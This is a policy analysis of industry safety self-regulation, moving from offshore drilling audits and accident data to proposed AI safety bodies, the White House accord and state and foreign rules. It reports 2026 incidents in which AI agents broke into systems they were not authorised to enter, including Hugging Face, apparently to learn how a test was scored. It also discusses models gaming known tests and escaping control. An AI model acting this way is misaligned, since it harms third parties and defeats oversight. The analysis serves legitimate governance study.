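Operators sent in more than 240 audit reports in the programme's first four cycles. The first cycle, which ended in mid-2014, showed mainly that companies were beginning to set up their systems. By the fourth, from late 2020 to late 2023, every operator had a programme for each of the 17 elements and largely followed its own procedures. BSEE analysed the 50 reports from that cycle and found that 12 elements had improved.

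The other five had not. Most deficiencies concerned hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance, and safe work practices, including contractor management. Management of change was also a frequent problem, especially for deepwater operators. Auditors had found a similar pattern in earlier cycles, and BSEE described progress as stalled. Four of these five elements are the ones the MMS had wanted to make compulsory in 2009. The regulator had identified the industry's main weaknesses before the blowout, and more than ten years of compulsory management systems had not fixed them.

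A better auditor may find more faults, so a deficiency in an audit does not mean that a company has become less safe. But the operators' plans for correcting deficiencies suggest that some treated the audit as paperwork. Many plans proposed to amend a document or restock protective gear without dealing with the cause of the problem. Buying more gloves, for instance, will not prevent another shortage for long unless someone is responsible for checking the supply. Deficiencies from earlier audits also came back. BSEE proposed to warn companies' leaders that it could punish a failure to correct faults properly.

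The audits also missed much of the most dangerous work. Almost every deepwater production platform had been through at least one SEMS audit, but the typical drilling rig had not been audited for several years, if ever. Auditors also rarely looked at well abandonment. The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig, and its crew were temporarily abandoning a well when it blew out, so the audits were weakest on the kind of operation that had prompted their creation. BSEE planned to recommend that operators include every type of facility in future audits.

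BSEE partly blamed its own rule, which it thought emphasised documents too much and did too little to make companies manage their risks as a whole. The ACC's certification of chemical plants may have had the same weakness.

### COS's figures and the companies they leave out

COS collects accident figures from its members and has published them in annual reports since April 2015. Oil & Gas Online's *Center For Offshore Safety Report Highlights Industry's Safety Performance* (2015) quotes Charlie Williams, then COS's executive director, as saying the industry was "even safer than before". The first report covered only 2013, and one year of members' figures could not establish that the industry had become safer.

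The National Academies put COS members' share of offshore production at about 60% in their 2023 review. COS says its members accounted for 78% of offshore activity by 2024. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, found the 78% figure consistent with the regulator's data on hours worked, but found large gaps in COS's record of deaths.

| | Deaths in COS's reports | Occupational deaths in BSEE's data |
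|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 12 |

According to the blog, the 2024 death occurred during work for a COS member, so COS apparently should have counted it. Most of the other missing deaths (all five in 2022 and one in 2021) happened at facilities whose operators did not belong to COS, which explains why COS did not count them.

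This could be evidence that members are safer. If they did about 70% of the work over the five years and were no safer than other companies, one would expect about eight of the 12 deaths at their operations. The blog's account implies between four and six. But four of the five deaths in 2022 happened in a single helicopter crash on a platform, so one accident could account for the whole difference. Even if members are safer, the reason may be that COS attracted companies that were already careful.

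The list of absentees suggests that it has. The blog lists several sizeable operators outside COS, including Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024. Only two drilling contractors were members. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not a member, so COS's figures include accidents on its rigs only when it works for a company that is. This is the reverse of the adverse selection that Lenox and King found in Responsible Care, where dirtier companies were more likely to join. COS membership does little for a company's reputation with customers, since buyers of crude oil rarely ask who produced it. Companies with poor records, which an industry body most needs to reach, therefore have little reason to join.

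The blog nevertheless credits COS with strengthening companies' management systems and spreading good practice. It proposes moving data collection to a body with no ties to an advocacy organisation, requiring every operator to take part, and naming the companies responsible for serious accidents.

### The regulator's figures

The government's figures cover all operators, not just COS members. According to BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025), every operator must report its employees' and contractors' injuries separately each year, along with the hours they worked. These figures can be used to calculate injury rates, which matter because a fall in drilling would reduce the number of injuries even if the work became no safer.

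According to BSEE, such rates had levelled off by 2022 and some had got worse, which fits the stalled progress in the audits. But the figures cannot show whether the reforms made the industry safer than it was before the disaster, because reporting became compulsory only in 2010, the year of the blowout, and almost any later year would look good by comparison.

The regulator's yearly tables used to combine what operators reported with its own records of accidents and inspections. The Marine Minerals Administration (MMA), which replaced BSEE in July 2026, acknowledges in its *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) that readers were often unsure which figures came from which source.

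BP's history shows the danger of relying on injury rates. In 2009 the company reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period that included the Texas City explosion and the Alaskan leak. The Macondo blowout followed in 2010. Investigators of the Texas City accident found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as preventing falls, but had neglected process safety, such as preventing explosions. The Macondo blowout killed nearly as many workers in one night as ordinary offshore accidents did from 2020 to 2024.

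### The National Academies' assessment

The National Academies reviewed the reforms in 2023 and called compulsory SEMS potentially the most significant of them. They found that operators had made progress in using the systems but were unevenly committed to them. They described COS as an active forum where companies develop good practice and compare early signs of trouble, although mostly the biggest operators and contractors took part in its data-sharing.

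Nobody can separate COS's contribution to safety from those of many other changes made at the same time, just as nobody can separate INPO's from the NRC's. API adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards. A 2016 rule strengthened the requirements for blowout preventers and well design, although BSEE relaxed parts of it in 2019 in response to industry proposals. BSEE also began to focus more inspections on the operators and facilities that seemed most dangerous. Companies removed ageing platforms from shallow water and formed two organisations to cap a runaway well, which could make a future spill much smaller even if blowouts remained just as likely. The National Academies expected changes like these to reduce risk.

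The assessment is less encouraging about workers' willingness to report problems. BSEE funds SafeOCS, a confidential reporting system. By July 2022, companies responsible for 92% of offshore production were sending it accident and near-miss data, but they were a small share of the companies working offshore, and reports from individual workers were rare. SafeOCS is modelled on an aviation system that receives about 100,000 reports a year. Airline staff have legal protection for reporting most of their own mistakes, but offshore workers do not, and BSEE says that only Congress could strengthen the law on whistleblowers.

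A few weeks before the blowout, researchers surveyed Transocean's crews, including the one on the Deepwater Horizon. About 46% of crew members felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rules now give every offshore worker the authority to stop dangerous work, but the National Academies found continuing concern about whether workers felt safe using it. At the Peach Bottom and Hamaoka nuclear plants, insiders and contractors exposed problems that inspectors had missed. An audit every three years is even less likely to catch problems that workers are afraid to report.

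### Rules and inspections in 2025 and 2026

The regulator's recent plans would strengthen the SEMS rule while relaxing some others. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a proposal to adopt the fourth edition of RP 75, change the audit requirements and cover the cybersecurity of offshore control systems. It also describes a plan for all future offshore regulations to expire five years after they take effect unless the department extends them. Without an extension, a new SEMS rule might lapse as CFATS did.

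The same agenda includes a revision of the 2023 rule on blowout preventers. The revision followed a presidential order to promote energy production. In February 2026 BSEE proposed to give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The change is modest, but a later investigation delays any warning to other companies with the same equipment.

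A proposal from August 2026 would go further in the Arctic. According to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, the proposal would drop a separate planning document and revise the requirements for exploratory drilling, including those for containment equipment and for a second rig that can drill a relief well. The Interior Department says the changes would give operators more flexibility and that it could still impose extra safeguards.

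The largest change is to the regulator. After the blowout, the government divided the MMS so that the officials who enforced safety no longer worked for the agency that leased out the seabed. On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary reunited leasing and safety in the Marine Minerals Administration. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps existing rules in force and leaves revenue collection with a separate office. It argues that the companies' operational failures, not the MMS's structure, caused the disaster, and that the two agencies duplicated each other's work.

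Environmental groups oppose the merger. The NRDC argues in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the merger restores a conflict of interest the commission had warned about. The evidence for that conflict is mixed. The National Academies found no compelling evidence that the MMS or BSEE had acted improperly, but the MMS did leave safety management voluntary for 19 years. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe said the merger came from a long-standing wish for efficiency, not oil industry pressure.

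In 2025 the department oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures and carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures. The order tells the new agency's director to expand and modernise inspections and to report on this within a year. The number of visits will not be enough to judge the result, because inspectors could make fewer visits and still reduce the risk of a blowout if they spent more time on drilling rigs, which the SEMS audits have often missed.

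API has not always asked for weaker rules. In comments on a proposed change to the financial guarantees that offshore companies must provide, API (2026) called the existing regulations "well-reasoned and workable". It noted that its members included former owners of offshore leases. If a lease's current owner goes bankrupt, the government can make previous owners pay to plug the wells and remove the platforms, so these members have an interest in whether other companies can meet their obligations. Oil companies are financially liable for one another in few other ways, and this liability covers closing an oil field, not damage from a blowout.

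## The AI companies' own safety bodies

AI developers had a shared safety body three years before they began planning SAFA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, but not in response to a disaster. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given time. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and by July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

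The Forum's members fund it. Its staff publish technical reports on subjects such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In October 2023, its founders and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety.

The Forum comes closest to INPO's work when it shares information. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models' safeguards, attempts at misuse and dangerous new capabilities. This is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the Forum has no inspectors, grades or penalties, so a member that ignores a warning has little to fear from it. It does not even make members report on their own progress, which Responsible Care required in its early years.

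### Do the 2026 incidents count as an accident?

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke into systems they were not authorised to enter. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website, and the government called the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

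These events did far less harm than Bhopal or Deepwater Horizon. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), written in November, notes that the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Three Mile Island released little radiation, yet it convinced utilities that an accident at one plant could put them all out of business. The 2026 incidents have had some of the same effect on AI companies. The Australian government published the recommendations of its review of the break-in and, on the same day, announced plans to regulate every frontier developer operating in the country, not just OpenAI.

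The incidents did not prompt the idea of a new industry body, though. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his proposal on 14 July after briefing officials and other chief executives for months. Hugging Face disclosed the attack two days later, according to OpenAI's August report on the incident.

The US government had already put pressure on AI companies. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI significantly changed one of its own models at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought these demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). INPO's founders mainly feared another accident. AI companies also had reason to fear another sudden government order, so a body that made government approval predictable would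 help them even if it prevented no accidents.

A better comparison for the attack on Hugging Face may be the valve that stuck at Davis-Besse 18 months before Three Mile Island. That near miss never served as a warning, but the attack still could if developers learn from it how their own agents might escape from a test.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis modelled his standards body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers. He expected AI companies to pay most of the cost, since large-scale testing needs expensive computers and experts whom the companies would otherwise hire. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. The other seats would go to industry, government and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

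According to the Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model was dangerously good at cyberattacks or biology, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

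The body would update its tests every quarter at first. It would eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it safer. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

He expected companies to take part willingly because the "frontier" label would bring prestige. That may be true, but the label would show only that a model was powerful, so it would give companies a reason to submit their models for testing but no reason to make them safer. An INPO grade of 1 is also an honour, but a plant earns it by running well.

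FINRA has legal authority as well as prestige. Federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, though they can appeal to the SEC. Hassabis's body would have comparable power only in its second stage, when failing a review could keep a model off the American market.

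Even with that power, FINRA has missed serious fraud. In 2009 a committee of its board reported that FINRA's predecessor had received several credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, a Texas financier. His $7 billion fraud continued until 2009.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a government agency. In a June essay he proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The AI agency would have legal power to block unsafe models. It would not rely on money from the companies it judged, but it might struggle to match their salaries, as the oil spill commission said of offshore inspectors. Hassabis's proposed body could afford the experts but would rely on the industry's money.

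Neither design would easily reach developers abroad. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body could make Chinese companies submit their models. The body could try to keep those models out of the American market, but that would do little about a model that anyone can already download.

### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks it looked as if the US government might adopt something like Hassabis's plan. In July, Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The proposal left unclear how the regulator would be funded, what it would test and what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor because its job is to protect investors, and it has no particular expertise in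 judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The White House drafted an executive order. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese account of The Information's reporting, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use. Both explanations may be right, since the chief executives' objections could have strengthened the position of officials who already disliked the plan.

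Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted federal supervision, but the White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. In 1991, by contrast, API asked the regulator to hold back a rule while the industry wrote its own standard. Other companies did help to keep government out, but Meta opposed the industry's alternative too. Zuckerberg has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

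Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for an industry slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

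### What SAFA would do

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create SAFA without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

According to 李, SAFA would have four main jobs: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accrediting independent auditors, and defining what companies must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made. The last job could matter a great deal. If a company has promised to test its models "thoroughly", for example, nobody can show that it broke its promise until someone defines a thorough test.

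The group planning SAFA had not yet decided whether the body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough money or expertise to keep up. Some members of the group wanted SAFA to supplement CAISI's tests with its own. They had not settled how to divide the work, so there was a risk that both bodies would run the same test or that each would leave it to the other.

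The plan also did not settle who would join or how SAFA would enforce its standards. SAFA would set the thresholds that decide which models need an assessment. The planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, though their models might qualify later. If SAFA cannot penalise even the companies that join, its standards will depend on those companies' goodwill, as the Forum's do.

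| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA (plans in September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | None | Federal oversight | None |
| Tests models itself | No | Yes, up to 30 days before release | Undecided |
| Accredits auditors | No | Would encourage outside auditors | Yes |
| Penalty for failing | None | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not set out |

The group was considering several people to run SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had been Joe Biden's science adviser; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. Both would have conflicts of interest, because SAFA might have to decide whether to accredit METR as an auditor, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.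 Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a field with few experts, but a body without a government supervisor needs clear rules for handling them.

Some people inside the industry are sceptical of the idea too. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by founding another organisation.

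SAFA is best treated as a plan until the companies themselves announce its launch. OpenAI has confirmed only that it was working on a body with the other two companies, and The Information's sources gave only a target date. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports on a White House meeting with all three companies on 3 December but does not mention SAFA. The deadlines it reports are for things each company must do individually.

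### The White House accord

Those deadlines come from a separate agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super intelligence" is simply the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary and only 308 words long. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four commitments:

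1. Each company will use internal controls to monitor its models during training and after release.
2. An internal team will oversee the controls and deal with any problems.
3. An outside party will independently assess the company's safety practices.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside assessor.

The Center for AI Safety thinks these commitments add little to what the leading developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

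The accord reaches further than SAFA in two ways. Meta and Nvidia signed it, although their chief executives had opposed the planned regulator. It also covers training, which matters because the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. A body that first sees a model 30 days before release could be too late to prevent a similar attack. In December the companies agreed more specifically to make sure models do not get into other systems "in unexpected ways".

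At that meeting they also agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They promised to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before the minimum standards exist. Each company will also choose its own auditor before SAFA or anyone else has agreed how to accredit auditors.

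The accord has no penalties, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to penalize companies that break it. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. It would have to show that the company had misled people about something that mattered to them as customers. The case would be fairly easy if a company claimed to have an outside auditor but had not hired one. The FTC would struggle if the company had hired a lenient auditor, because the accord does not specify how thorough the assessment must be. A promise to "aim" for a committee meeting would be even harder to enforce.

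The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order telling the company to stop and can seek fines if the company breaks it. That could take years. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said new generations of models arrive within weeks of one another. He called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026).

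The accord leaves room for such a law, since it suggests that turning the commitments into law "may make sense" over time. But the administration has mostly moved away from regulating AI. It had already cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws.

### Binding rules elsewhere

On 10 November 2026, Australia announced its plan for binding rules. Frontier developers operating there would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. A new regulator, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute, could impose "significant penalties". These duties overlap heavily with the accord's commitments and SAFA's planned work, but companies would have to accept them to operate in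 Australia. The government had not yet published a bill, a starting date or the threshold for which companies would be covered.

California may go further. In November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel he had convened after the agents' attacks. The recommendations would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers would have to show that they could switch off their models, and they would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. State legislators could begin proposing bills in December.

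California already has laws to register AI auditors and set standards for them. The panel wants the state to license auditors as well, and to revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. SAFA's accreditation scheme would not remove that pressure if companies could still pick the most agreeable auditor on its list. Offshore oil companies can likewise choose which accredited firm audits their safety systems.

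Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. The proposal behind the bill covers only developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have an AI research budget of more than $1 billion a year. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review these developers and would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

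Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on incident reports, outside evaluation and risk disclosure. Like the single federal security law that the ACC wanted for chemical plants, it might be weaker than the state laws it replaced. If California adopted its panel's recommendations, the bill could override the state's 48-hour deadline for incident reports.

Some governments have instead sought new promises. Canada and five other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent tests, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody had explained how to enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration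 on AI safety and security*.

### Cartel or safety body?

Although Cohere signed the Paris call, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

The worry is reasonable because a safety standard can also keep out competitors. Suppose SAFA required $20 million of tests before each release. That would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but a fifth for one that earns $100 million. Hassabis's plan reduces this danger by exempting start-ups with weaker models and giving open-source developers seats on the board. SAFA's three founders were still working out who could join and which tests members' models would have to pass. Some people in the industry feared that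 open-source developers would have little say.

A related problem is that American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wanted the leading developers to coordinate how fast they advance, but he acknowledged that this could break the law and said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google over an alleged agreement to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

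The accord might help, since it commits the signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this clause could be the accord's most important part if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. It would be a weak waiver, though, because a voluntary accord does not change antitrust law. An administration can decide not to prosecute companies for meeting, but private companies and state governments can still sue.

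Two Supreme Court cases about stockbrokers show why supervision matters here. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct telephone connections to a nonmember dealer in Texas and refused to explain why. The court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review its decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed the exchange to fix brokers' commissions because the SEC supervised those rates.

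The cases concern securities law, so they do not settle what AI companies may do. But they suggest that a supervised body could discipline companies, and perhaps coordinate a slowdown, with much less legal risk than SAFA. Supervision would also address part of Gomez's complaint, because a developer shut out of the market by an unfair standard could appeal to someone other than its competitors. When the White House dropped its plan, the three companies lost that legal protection as well as the power to make others join.

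### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A regulator backed INPO, and its members had unusually strong reasons to care about one another's safety. AI companies share some of those reasons. They are few in number, with six signing the White House accord, compared with INPO's 26 utilities in 2010. The public may also struggle to tell one company's agents from another's, so a disaster at one could damage them all.

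But AI companies compete much more directly than utilities did. A utility with a reactor shut for repairs rarely lost customers to another utility, at least before states opened electricity markets to competition. An AI developer that holds back a model for a month may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Some of those competitors are abroad, while American utilities could not lose customers to foreign reactors. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed this partly on American efforts to require government approval.

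AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which makes the owner of every large reactor help pay for a serious accident at any of them. A similar law for AI could require five companies to share equally any damage above $500 million. If one company's agents did $3 billion of damage, the five would divide the remaining $2.5 billion and owe $500 million each. Four of them would be paying for another company's mistake, so they would have good reason to ask how their competitors test agents. A joint insurer could go further and charge careless companies more, as NEIL does for plants with poor INPO grades. Without such an arrangement, a competitor's accident hurts a developer mainly through damage to its reputation and any new rules that follow, and might even bring it customers.

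The AI industry also lacks agreed measures of safe operation. INPO could count emergency shutdowns and watch crews handle emergencies in a simulator, because engineers broadly agreed on how a well-run reactor behaves. Many of the tests in Hassabis's plan would measure what a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack. These tests are important, but they would not measure how well the company controls the model. A cautious company might contain a very dangerous model more securely than a careless company contains a weaker one.

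Incident reports could fill some of that gap, especially if companies also reported how much work their agents did. If one company had ten unauthorised break-ins over a million hours of agents' work and another had five over 100,000 hours, the second company's rate would be five times as high. The offshore regulator collects working hours alongside injuries for the same reason. But a company that monitors its agents closely will also find more break-ins, so a low rate could mean good control or poor monitoring. SAFA's reporting rules would have to set a minimum level of monitoring for companies to be compared fairly.

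Peer evaluation would also be difficult. INPO borrows staff from one utility to inspect another, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers study an unreleased model. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed may work better. They would resemble the six General Electric engineers who worked beside the crews at Peach Bottom and saw misconduct that INPO's visiting teams had missed. Those engineers went to the NRC when the plant's managers ignored them. Embedded evaluators at AI companies need a similar body to report to, and protection when they report.

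Employees need protection too. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and complained that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. California already protects some AI whistleblowers, and Newsom's panel wants to extend that protection to contractors and former employees.

The regulator behind INPO is the hardest part of its position to copy. The export controls of June 2026 showed that Washington can get a company to withdraw a model, but they are a trade law and don't provide a system for judging safety. Anthropic's bill would create a clearer power to halt models, with a high threshold. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack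 or the model's escape from its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model.

These limits would protect companies from the kind of sudden order they objected to in June. They would also make it hard to do what the NRC did at Peach Bottom, which it closed because the plant was so badly run, not because it had identified a particular imminent accident. If SAFA found an AI company run that badly and the company ignored SAFA, the government might have to wait for a specific danger before stepping in.
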